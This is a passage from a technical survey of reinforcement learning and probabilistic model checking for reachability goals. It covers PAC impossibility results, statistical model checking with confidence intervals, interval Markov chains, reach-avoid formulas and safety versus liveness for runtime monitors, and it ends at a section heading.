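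Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an objective in linear temporal logic allows such a guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. F≤100 goal meets this condition because the outcome is certain after 100 steps, but F goal does not, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so later. Alur and colleagues independently obtained the same negative result for reachability and for safety, the requirement that something bad never happens.

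The proof for F goal uses two environments that differ only in which action leads where:

| Action | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a | goal with probability p, otherwise no change | trap with probability p, otherwise no change |
| b | trap with probability p, otherwise no change | goal with probability p, otherwise no change |

In the first environment, a policy that always chooses a reaches the goal almost surely, and one that always chooses b never does. In the second, the actions' effects are swapped. The two environments produce identical data until the learner has seen the agent leave its initial state. A policy that chooses each action half of the time reaches the goal with probability only 0.5. So without further information, the learner will fail to find a near-optimal policy at least half the time in one of the two environments.

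After N samples, the learner has seen no informative transition with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The failure probability is therefore at least half of that in one of the environments, and keeping it below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. No fixed number of samples is enough for all values of p. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

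A deadline of 100 steps removes the problem with the same pair of environments. The right action then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ and the wrong one with probability zero. If p is tiny, both values are close to zero, so even the wrong action is within ε of the best. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the learner soon sees an informative transition. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 23,000 samples are enough for any p. For a deadline of a million steps, the same reasoning gives about 230 million samples, so the guarantee exists for every deadline but requires more samples as the deadline grows.

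Yang and colleagues prove the general result for finite deadlines by turning the formula into an ordinary reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed. Discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees for a similar reason. The distant future has almost no effect on the value, so very rare transitions don't matter.

They also tested existing algorithms for temporal logic objectives on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They repeated each training run many times to estimate the proportion of runs in which the policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, this proportion rose from zero to one as the number of samples increased, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples whether an algorithm has succeeded.

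### What extra knowledge makes possible

The impossibility result applies to algorithms that must work in every environment, so it may not apply if the user knows something about the environment.

One such piece of knowledge is the smallest transition probability, p_min. If an action can lead from some state to a trap, a learner that tries it there n times will miss that transition with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.001, about 4,600 tries are enough to rule out an unseen transition with 99% confidence. In the two environments of the proof, a known lower bound on p removes the difficulty. Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption in a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee in 2014. It can be realistic for a protocol or a game with known dice, but it is hard to justify for a robot in a street, where nobody knows the probability of the rarest event.

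Another possibility is to know roughly how long successful runs take. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 algorithm whose guarantee depends on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the goal over the runs that reach it. If this average is D for an optimal policy, at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than D/ε steps. A deadline of D/ε steps therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε, and the learner can train for the deadline instead. For agent A, where D is 1,000, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a deadline of 100,000 steps. Other algorithms assume a known mixing time, which measures how quickly the process settles into its long-run behaviour.

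A learner can also report how much it has established. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a given time and then returns a policy and an ε. In a difficult environment, ε can be 1, in which case the user knows that the algorithm guarantees nothing about the policy.

The developer may already have a policy that reaches the goal and only want a more efficient one. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, start from a base policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from every starting state. Simple engineering controllers often provide such a policy. Their agent normally takes the learned action only when it can update its value estimate to exceed the last accepted one by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise it takes the base policy's action. Because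 the estimates have a fixed upper limit, they can rise by this amount only finitely many times. The agent also takes a few further learned actions at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

Osinenko and colleagues prove that the resulting agent also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η. In their continuous-state setting, reaching the goal means coming arbitrarily close to the goal region. The guarantee has no deadline. The learned actions can lead the agent on a detour, and the proof ensures only that the base policy can still bring it back. A developer who needs the agent to arrive within 100 steps has to establish that separately.

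The average reward avoids the distortion of discounting, but it does not give a PAC guarantee, because rare transitions can change the long-run average completely. It can still provide convergence in the limit. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues showed in 2024 how to convert any objective in linear temporal logic into an average reward and learn a policy for it by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching one. The values of the learned policies tend to the optimum, but the analysis does not show how the speed of convergence depends on the environment.

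### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues obtain a stronger form of convergence without converting the objective into rewards. Their algorithm is not given p_min, so it runs in stages that use smaller and smaller guesses. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it uses the same number as the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. The stage has a PAC guarantee if 1/2ᵏ is at most p_min. Earlier stages, where the guess is too high, may give wrong results.

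The algorithm assumes a finite MDP with known states and actions and a simulator that it can reset to the initial state. Each stage works like this:

1. Run a large number of simulations. Mostly choose the actions that looked best after the previous stage, but with some fixed probability choose an action at random. Stop a simulation when it reaches the goal or appears to be stuck in a loop.
2. Estimate each transition probability from the counts and subtract a safety margin that shrinks as the counts grow.
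3. Find the sets of states in which the agent could stay forever, and merge each of them into a single state.
4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching the goal, using interval iteration.
5. Return the memoryless policy that looks best according to the upper bounds.

The safety margins leave some probability unassigned. The algorithm counts it as failure when computing the lower bound and as success when computing the upper bound. For example, if the algorithm has tried an action 10,000 times and accepts a 1% chance of error for each estimate, the margin is about 0.016. A transition that it saw in 3,000 of those tries then gets a probability of 0.284 instead of 0.3.

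Three facts lead to the main theorem. First, every finite MDP has a smallest positive transition probability, p_min, so the guess is low enough from some stage on. If p_min is 0.001, this happens at stage 10, because 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.00098. Second, the MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any such policy within the tolerance must be exactly optimal. Third, the failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability one.

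So with probability one, there is a stage after which the algorithm returns only optimal policies. This is stronger than the usual convergence, which would allow the policies to keep improving forever without becoming optimal. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the user never learns when that stage has been reached. The stage depends on p_min and the gap, which are both unknown.

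Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap. For an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, in which the transition probabilities of each action are fractions with a common denominator of at most D, the bound is

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|).

For the gamble example, with three states, two actions and D = 10, this is about 4 · 10⁻¹⁸, and the tolerance doesn't fall below it until stage 58. But the actual gap is 0.5, the difference between always being cautious and taking the gamble, and the smallest probability is 0.1, so the conditions of the theorem are already met at stage 4.

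The number of simulations is a more serious obstacle. For the same example at stage 4, the formula in the proof requires more than 10⁸⁰ samples of each transition. Palasamudram and colleagues call this number "astronomically large". Their implementation uses a much smaller number, which grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered. They also replace the test for loops with a faster heuristic. The theorem does not cover these changes, so the experiments show how a practical variant behaves but cannot confirm the guarantee.

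They ran this variant ten times on each of nine standard benchmark models with between 7 and 27,766 states. On all of them, the learned policy's probability of reaching the goal came within 0.01 of the optimum, usually by the second stage. This took between 55 samples, on the smallest model, and 569 million, on a model of a network protocol. On the largest model, the algorithm had visited only 3.9% of the states by then and still found a policy that reached the goal with an observed probability of 1.00. The result on one of the nine models is uninformative because the best possible probability there is 0, which makes every policy optimal.

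Palasamudram and colleagues could recognize the early successes because they knew the benchmarks' correct values. A user in an unknown environment has only the computed lower and upper bounds, which took much longer to converge. On the dining philosophers model, a classic resource-sharing problem, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

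## Errors in the model and evidence from test runs

A model checker computes its answers from a model, which may be wrong. A robot's wheels may slip on 25% of its moves instead of the 20% in the model, or the floor may have a hole that the modeler overlooked. Such errors affect the two properties very differently.

### Wrong probabilities

In a finite chain, whether P≥1 [F goal] holds depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so errors in the probabilities do not change the result as long as the model has the right transitions. Suppose agent A has a 0.001 probability of reaching its goal on each step in the model, but the true probability is 0.0005. It still reaches the goal with probability one, but takes 2,000 steps on average instead of 1,000. Its probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps drops from 0.095 to 0.049.

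A small enough error changes the bounded probability only a little. Let P(s, s′) be the transition probabilities in the model and R(s, s′) the real ones. The total variation distance between the two rows for a state s is

½ · Σ |P(s, s′) − R(s, s′)|.

For two Markov chains with the same states and goal, the total variation distance between their transition probabilities in a given state is the amount of probability that has to move between next states to turn one chain's row into the other's. If this distance is at most η in every state outside the goal, the probability of reaching the goal within k steps differs between the two chains by at most k·η.

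The proof follows the recursion. Let xₖ(s) be the value in the model and yₖ(s) the real value. Outside the goal,

xₖ(s) − yₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·(xₖ₋₁(s′) − yₖ₋₁(s′)) + Σ (P(s, s′) − R(s, s′))·yₖ₋₁(s′).

The first sum is an average of the differences for k − 1 steps. The second is at most η in size, because moving an amount η of probability between values from 0 to 1 cannot change their average by more than η. So the difference is zero for k = 0 and grows by at most η with each step.

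For agent A with its success probability halved, η is 0.0005. The bound for 100 steps is 0.05, and the actual change is 0.046.

No such bound exists without a time limit. In the model, agent C reaches its goal with probability 0.00003 per step and a trap with probability 0.00001, so it eventually succeeds with probability 0.75. If the real probabilities are both 0.00002, η is only 0.00001, but the probability of eventual success falls to 0.5. The same error changes the probability of success within 100 steps by at most 0.001.

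### A transition that the model leaves out

Now suppose the model of agent A has the right success probability but omits a trap, which the agent enters with probability 0.0001 on each step. The agent then stays where it is with probability 0.9989 instead of 0.999, so η is 0.0001. Its real probability of reaching the goal within k steps is

(0.001 / 0.0011) · (1 − 0.9989ᵏ).

| Step limit | In the model | With the trap | Bound k·η on the difference |
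|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0952 | 0.0947 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.607 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 1 |
| none | 1 | 0.909 | no bound |

The probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps changes by less than 0.0005. The probability of reaching it eventually falls from 1 to 0.909, so P≥1 [F goal] changes from true to false.

A missing transition can make P≥1 [F goal] hold in the model but not in reality only if the agent can take it before reaching the goal and it leads to a trap. If it leads to a detour from which the goal is still reachable, the agent arrives later but still with probability one. A cautious modeler can make the opposite mistake by giving every move a tiny chance of a fatal breakdown. P≥1 [F goal] is then false for any agent that has to move, whether or not such a breakdown can happen.

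### Ranges of probabilities

A modeler who is unsure of a probability can give a range instead, which makes the model an interval Markov chain. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, studies chains whose ranges may exclude their endpoints, and shows why this matters with a two-state example. The system either moves from the start state to the goal or stays where it is, and nothing is known about the probability of moving.

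If the probability of moving can be anywhere in [0, 1], it may be zero, in which case the system never moves. If the range is (0, 1), which excludes the endpoints, the system has some fixed, positive chance of moving on each step and reaches the goal with probability one. Earlier methods replaced open ranges with closed ones. This approximates the possible probabilities as closely as one likes, but it can change the answer to a yes-or-no question.

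A range can mean either that the probability is fixed but unknown or that it may change each time the system visits the state. In Sproston's example of the second kind, the system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. These probabilities all lie in (0, 1), but the system reaches the goal with a total probability of only about 0.71. The agent at the open door had the same problem because its policy changed over time, whereas here the environment changes.

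| Range for the move to the goal | Fixed but unknown | May change at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | P≥1 [F goal] may be false | may be false |
| (0, 1) | true | may be false |
| [0.0005, 0.002] | true | true |

A positive lower limit settles the question under both meanings, because the system then has at least that chance on every attempt. Sproston gives polynomial-time algorithms for both.

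If the probability of agent A's possible trap is given as [0, 0.0001], the probability-one property can't be decided, because the trap may not exist. If the range is (0, 0.0001], the property is false. The probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps is between 0.0947 and 0.0952 in either case, so someone who needs only that number doesn't have to find out whether the trap is impossible or just very rare.

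### Counting successes in 100-step episodes

A tester can estimate P=? [F≤100 goal] without a model by running the agent. The tester fixes the policy, runs many independent episodes of up to 100 steps, each from the agent's start, and calculates the share that reach the goal. This is the simplest form of statistical model checking, which estimates or tests a probability by simulating runs.

Hoeffding's bound gives the number of episodes that is always enough. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the tester needs

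n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Episodes | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 |
| 18,445 | ±0.01 |
| 1,844,440 | ±0.001 |

The formula does not contain the number of states, so a chain with a billion states needs no more episodes than one with ten. The tester also doesn't need to know the transitions. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) points out that bounded properties allow statistical guarantees even if the system is a complete black box.

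Hoeffding's bound requires more episodes than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. This interval contains the success probabilities under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. If 10 of 100 episodes succeed, the 95% interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. If the true probability were 0.049, 10 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.176, 10 or fewer would have the same chance. Hoeffding's bound gives a wider interval, from 0 to 0.236. For a margin of ±0.01, Clopper–Pearson needs 9,701 episodes in the worst case, when about half of them succeed.

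The interval in many introductory textbooks,

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of successes, can be badly wrong near 0 and 1. If all 100 episodes succeed, it runs from 1 to 1 and leaves no room for error at all. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as promised, whatever that value is. Of the tools they surveyed, five out of eight used a sound method by default when the user fixed the number of runs, and PRISM was among the other three. When the user gave a margin of error instead, only two out of ten did.

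All these calculations assume that the episodes are independent and follow the same chain. Episodes recorded while the agent is still learning violate this assumption because its policy is changing. Episodes run in a simulator give estimates for the simulator's chain. If each row of that chain's transition matrix is within 0.0001 of the real one, the real 100-step probability is within 0.01 of the simulated one. An estimate of 0.95 ± 0.01 from the simulator then becomes 0.95 ± 0.02 for the real agent.

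### A hundred runs without a failure

Suppose all 100 test runs reach the goal. If the agent failed with probability f, this would happen with probability (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% for f = 0.0295. So at 95% confidence, the agent may fail in almost 3% of its runs. At the same confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 successful runs in a row, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956.

The bound never reaches zero, however long the series of test runs is. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing control policies with guarantees, uses a theorem of this form. If the test ends without a counterexample, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of failure is at most ε, where the user can choose any positive ε.

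One of the two versions of the delivery robot cannot fall into the pit before its first delivery, and the other does so in about two runs in a million. A tester would need about 1.5 million runs of the second version to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

A single run can sometimes settle whether a property holds. If a run ends in the pit and the tester knows that the robot cannot get out, then P≥1 [F goal] is false. If a run reaches the goal, then P>0 [F goal] is true, but runs alone can never prove P≥1 [F goal].

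F goal is also difficult to test because it has no deadline. A tester who counted every run cut off after 100 steps as a failure would make the same mistake as a learning algorithm that treats truncations as terminations, and would estimate agent A's probability of eventually reaching the goal at about 0.095 instead of 1. Running more episodes would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes using runs of fixed length to estimate long-run properties, because the method provides no statistical confidence in the estimate, even if the estimate is accurate.

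### Transitions nobody has seen

Evidence that the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability one has to come from the transition graph, which the tester can learn only by watching transitions. Seeing a transition once shows that it exists, but one the tester has never seen may be impossible or just rare.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has landed only on tails. No matter how many tosses a tester has seen, they cannot tell whether the probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 or 0. The same problem rules out PAC guarantees for learning a policy that reaches the goal.

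As in learning, it helps to know the smallest transition probability, p_min, or a lower bound on it. If p_min is 0.01, 299 visits to a state are enough to rule out an unseen transition there with 95% confidence, and 459 are enough for 99%. If p_min is 0.0001, which would cover agent A's trap, 95% confidence requires 29,956 visits.

To trust the whole graph, the tester has to rule out every possible transition that was not observed. A grid of 36 cells where the agent can only stay or move to a neighboring cell has at most 180 possible transitions. If the tester divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, every cell that the agent reaches needs 815 visits, again for p_min = 0.01. The two graph searches can then decide P≥1 [F goal] on the observed graph, and the verdict is right with at least 95% confidence.

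An episode may not pass through every cell, so collecting the required number of visits to a cell can take many more episodes than visits. If the agent reaches a cell in only one episode out of a hundred, 815 visits take about 81,500 episodes. A tester who can start the agent in any cell needs far fewer episodes.

In principle, a tester who knows p_min and the number of states N could also rule out traps by observing enough successful runs in a row. If the agent can reach a trap before the goal, it does so with probability at least p_min raised to the power N − 1. But with p_min = 0.01 and only 12 states, the tester would have to rule out failure probabilities as small as 10⁻²², so watching individual transitions is far more practical.

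Daca and colleagues describe two ways to obtain p_min. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can read p_min from a model in PRISM's language without constructing its states. Kueffner and colleagues discuss systems with uncertain error rates, for which nobody may know a lower limit but engineers can list the possible transitions. The tester then knows the graph from the start and has to estimate only the probabilities.

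### When to stop a run

Statistical model checking of F goal requires determining when a run that has not reached the goal never will. According to Brázdil and colleagues, most statistical model checking algorithms avoid this problem by handling only time-bounded or discounted properties.

Early methods for unbounded properties needed a lot of information about the model. Some used the full graph to rule out endless runs. One stopped each run at random and relied on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which is as hard to compute as the probability itself. Another used p_min and the number of states to calculate in advance how long each run had to be, but this length grows exponentially with the number of states.

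Daca and colleagues need only p_min, because their method watches each run as it unfolds:

1. If the run reaches the goal, stop and count a success.
2. Otherwise, look for a set of states in which the run has been going around without leaving.
3. When the run has visited every state in this set often enough, conclude that it cannot leave, stop, and count a failure.

The conclusion in step 3 may be wrong, because the set may have an exit that the run has not yet taken. Any exit leads from one of the set's states with probability at least p_min, so the run is unlikely to have missed it after enough visits to each state. For p_min = 0.01, 500 visits to each state give more than 99% confidence that the set has no exit. A run can form several such sets before it settles in one, so the method requires more visits each time a new set appears.

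For the version of agent A with the trap and p_min = 0.0001, a threshold of 29,956 visits almost never causes the method to mistake the start state for a trap, because the agent stays there that long with probability below 10⁻¹². But every run that enters the trap has to continue for almost 30,000 more steps, whereas a run that tests F≤100 goal takes at most 100 steps in total.

Measuring the average number of steps to the goal is harder still, because a few extremely long runs can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound estimate is possible in theory for a finite chain, using a limit on run length similar to the tail bound for late arrivals. But for a chain with five states and p_min = 0.05, that limit is more than 100 million times the number of states. They propose a lower bound instead. With 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, the tester replaces the longest 1% of recorded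 times with zero and takes the average. For agent A, this gives about 944 steps, compared with the true average of 1,000. No comparable upper bound is available in practice.

### Testing a formula and its negation

Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) handle the missing time limit differently in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*. They test a formula and its negation at the same time, over longer and longer horizons. Their method also searches for a good policy, but it is easier to understand for a fixed policy.

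The version of agent A with the trap eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.909. A tester can confirm P≥0.8 [F goal] by showing that the agent reaches the goal within some number of steps with probability above 0.8, which is true for any limit of at least 1,927 steps. A tester can refute P≥0.95 [F goal] by showing that the agent enters the trap with probability above 0.05, which is true for any limit of at least 726 steps. In each case, either the confirming or the refuting test eventually succeeds, provided that the tester knows which transitions are possible and can therefore recognize the trap.

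The method also assumes that the true probability differs from the threshold. This assumption fails for P≥1 [F goal] whenever the property is true, because the true probability is then exactly 1. For agent A without the trap, the probability of reaching the goal within k steps never exceeds 1 and the probability of entering a trap never exceeds 0, so neither test can succeed and the procedure would run forever.

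Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten random MDPs with 3 to 40 states and nine models of dice with up to 1,369 states. The program was given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and all its answers were correct. The thresholds were typically about 0.1 away from the true probabilities, so these tests did not cover the difficult case, where the two are nearly equal.

### Estimating the chain

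A third approach is to estimate every transition probability from counts, as Palasamudram and colleagues do when learning a policy, and analyze the result as an interval Markov chain, or as an interval MDP if choices remain. Each transition gets a share of the permitted risk of error. A checker then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the goal that are consistent with all the intervals.

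In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reduce the number of samples needed by using tighter confidence intervals than Hoeffding's and skipping unnecessary estimates. If a state has only one possible next state, the probability of moving there is 1. If it has two, estimating one probability also gives the other. Inside an end component, a set of connected states in which some policy can stay forever, changing the probabilities does not change the best chance of reaching the goal as long as the same transitions remain possible. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their experiments.

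The estimated chain can be used for many queries, including ones with other step limits, but estimating a single 100-step value this way can take far more data than testing it directly. Under the bound k·η, a margin of ±0.01 would require every row to be accurate to within 0.0001. By Hoeffding's bound, that takes about 184 million visits to each state, even if each state has only two possible next states. Direct testing achieves the same margin with 18,445 episodes, or at most 1.8 million steps in total. This comparison overstates the data needed for the chain, since k·η is a worst case and a checker can compute the effect of the intervals for the actual chain.

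For P≥1 [F goal], it matters most whether each transition's interval contains zero. The interval always contains zero if the transition has never occurred, but can exclude it once the transition has occurred. Suppose agent A has spent 29,956 steps in its start state without entering a trap. At 95% confidence, the probability of entering a trap on a step from that state lies in [0, 0.0001]. If the success probability is known, this interval determines the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps to within 0.0005. It does not settle whether P≥1 [F goal] holds unless p_min, the known lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities, is above 0.0001.

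### Sampling until the interval is narrow

Most programs of this kind repeatedly collect samples, compute the intervals, and solve the interval model until the answer is precise enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published versions use the full permitted risk of error in every cycle, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

Each interval may contain the true probability 95% of the time when the tester fixes the number of samples in advance. But here the stopping time depends on the data, so sampling may stop when the interval happens to be wrong. In the extreme case, someone who keeps tossing a coin will almost surely reach a point where the usual 95% interval excludes the true probability, and could stop then. The published programs do not use such an extreme stopping rule. Those based on Hoeffding's inequality have such wide intervals that Kueffner and colleagues could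 not find a case in which they reliably failed.

A simple repair is to divide the risk among the cycles, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each one after that. The total stays below 5%, but the later intervals are wider than necessary because this method doesn't account for the fact that successive cycles share most of their data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however long the sampling goes on. The tester can therefore look at the results after every sample and stop at any time. In experiments, their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

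Their method still requires either the graph or p_min, and it must observe the system's exact state at every step. A tester who wants only the 100-step probability just needs to see whether the agent reached its goal within 100 steps.

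## Reaching the goal and avoiding harm

Neither property covers harm the agent causes on the way to its goal. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian on step 5 of every run and reaches its goal on step 20. P≥1 [F goal] is true for this robot, and P=? [F≤100 goal] returns 1. A robot that takes the same route without touching anyone gets the same results.

A modeler must label the harmful states, for example as "unsafe", before checking a property about harm. The grid-world model of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues has no collision state, so it can't be used to check a formula about collisions.

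### Four formulas for one robot

With the label in place, four formulas are useful:

```
P>=1 [ !"unsafe" U "goal" ]
P=? [ !"unsafe" U<=100 "goal" ]
P=? [ F<=100 "unsafe" ]
P=? [ F "unsafe" ]
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The first two formulas express reach-avoid properties, which require the agent to reach the goal without first entering an unsafe state. The last two concern the probability of harm, whether or not the agent reaches the goal.

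Suppose a robot waits at a busy crossing until it sees a gap in the traffic. Sometimes it misjudges the gap and hits someone, then drives on and reaches the goal one step later. The collision state is labeled "unsafe".

| State | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|
| waiting | goal (0.004), collision (0.001), waiting (0.995) |
| collision | goal (1) |
| goal | goal (1) |

The robot leaves the crossing with probability 0.005 on each step. When it leaves, it goes straight to the goal with probability 0.8. The probability that it leaves within 100 steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.394, and the probability that it leaves in that time and goes straight to the goal is 0.8 × 0.394 ≈ 0.315.

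| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| P≥1 [F goal] | true |
| P=? [F≤100 goal] | 0.394 |
| P≥1 [!unsafe U goal] | false (the probability is 0.8) |
| P=? [!unsafe U≤100 goal] | 0.315 |
| P=? [F≤100 unsafe] | 0.079 |
| P=? [F unsafe] | 0.2 |

Someone who tolerates a 10% chance of a collision would accept this robot based on its first 100 steps but reject it based on the whole run. The chance of a collision within 100 steps is low mainly because the robot is still waiting at that point in 61% of runs.

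The 0.315 also needs to be read alongside P=? [F≤100 unsafe], the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps, because late runs and collisions both count as failures. A second robot that reached the goal safely with probability 0.315 and hit someone in all other runs would get the same 0.315, but its probability of reaching an unsafe state would be 0.685, compared with 0.079 for the first robot.

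A checker can handle the reach-avoid properties with the same method it uses for `F "goal"`, after making every unsafe state outside the goal absorbing so that the agent can't leave it. The until operator requires the agent to be safe only before it reaches the goal, so reaching a state labelled both goal and unsafe counts as a success. To exclude such states, the modeler can write `"goal" & !"unsafe"` on the right-hand side of the operator.

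### Small risks over a long time

Reach-avoid properties also don't depend on what happens after the goal is first reached. Suppose the robot returns to the crossing after each delivery, so the goal state leads back to the waiting state. Its reach-avoid probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.315. But P=? [F≤100 unsafe] rises from 0.079 to 0.095, and P=? [F unsafe] rises from 0.2 to 1, because the robot keeps crossing forever and has a one-in-five chance of a collision each time.

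The same happens with any risk that never falls below some fixed positive level. A robot that patrols a warehouse indefinitely and has a 0.0001 chance of an accident on each step looks very safe over 100 steps:

| Steps | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 |
| no limit | 1 |

A robot that never moves may have no accidents at all, so a low probability of harm isn't enough either. This matters when the policy is still open. In an MDP, the smallest probability of harm may come from a policy that stays at home and the largest probability of arrival from one that crosses recklessly. PRISM therefore has multi-objective queries, which ask whether a single policy meets several requirements:

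```
multi(P>=0.8 [ F "goal" ], P<=0.05 [ F "unsafe" ])
```

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate the two concerns differently. The reward expresses the agent's task, and a PCTL formula limits how the agent may carry it out. One example is the reach-avoid requirement that the agent reach a goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. They admit that such a threshold can look arbitrary, but note that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components and a broader argument about what is acceptable.

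### What "safety" means in verification

In verification, the word "safety" has a technical meaning that does not involve harm. Lamport introduced it in 1977, together with "liveness". Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas precise for infinite sequences of states:

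- A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

F goal is a liveness property because the agent could always still reach the goal later. Adding the deadline alone makes it a safety property, F≤100 goal, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal by step 100 has permanently failed. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, similarly observed that requiring a system to respond to a request eventually is a classic liveness property, while requiring a response within a fixed time behaves much like a safety property.

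Many properties are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that each of them is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. For the robot, !unsafe U goal combines the safety property that it doesn't collide before reaching the goal with the liveness property that it eventually reaches the goal.

Alpern and Schneider require only that a "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point and be beyond repair. One of their examples of a safety property is first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a customer out of turn. For F≤100 goal, the bad thing is that 100 steps pass without the agent reaching the goal.

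Even "the robot hits someone within 100 steps" is a safety property in this sense, because once 100 steps have passed without a collision, no later collision can satisfy it. Similarly, "the robot eventually hits someone" is a liveness property. So when a paper reports that an agent satisfies a safety property, readers have to check the formula to see whether the property concerns harm.

### Watching a running agent

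The difference between safety and liveness properties matters for monitors, programs that observe a run while it happens and raise an alarm if it violates a property. According to *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), a finite prefix of a run can always reveal a violation of a safety property but never one of a liveness property.

| Property of a run | Class | When a monitor can report a violation | When it can report success |
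|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | liveness | never | on arrival |
| F≤100 goal | safety | at step 100 | on arrival |
| G !unsafe | safety | at the first harm | never |
| !unsafe U goal | neither | at a harm before the goal, but not if the agent only wanders | on arrival |
| !unsafe U≤100 goal | safety | at a harm before the goal, or at step 100 | on arrival |

An operator who wants an alarm when the agent gets stuck must therefore choose a deadline. The monitor for the last property in the table only counts steps and checks two labels.

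The table assumes that the monitor has no model of the agent's environment. A monitor that has the chain can often report a failure earlier. For example, it can do so when the ten-move agent still has ten moves to make and only nine steps left. On a finite chain, such a monitor almost surely detects any failure of F goal, by reporting when the agent enters a trap.

A PCTL formula with a threshold describes the whole chain rather than a single run, so one collision does not refute P≤0.1 [F unsafe], which permits a collision in up to one run out of ten. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to such formulas. It unfolds the chain into a tree of all its possible runs, with their probabilities, and replaces the finite prefix of a run with the part of the tree down to some depth.

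P≤0.1 [F unsafe] is then a safety property. The robot that makes a single delivery violates it because its probability of a collision is 0.2. The first 139 steps of the tree are enough to prove the violation, since the collision probability has passed 0.1 by then. P≥1 [F goal] is a liveness property because any tree of finite depth could continue so that every branch reaches the goal.

Whether the threshold is strict can matter. The same robot violates P<0.2 [F unsafe] because its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is exactly 0.2, although the probability of reaching one within any fixed number of steps is below 0.2. With the strict inequality, the formula is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

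Katoen and colleagues also prove that a property is a safety property exactly when every violation of it has a finite counterexample. If the property limits the probability of harm, the counterexample is a finite set of finite paths that lead to harm and whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

### Learning from counterexamples

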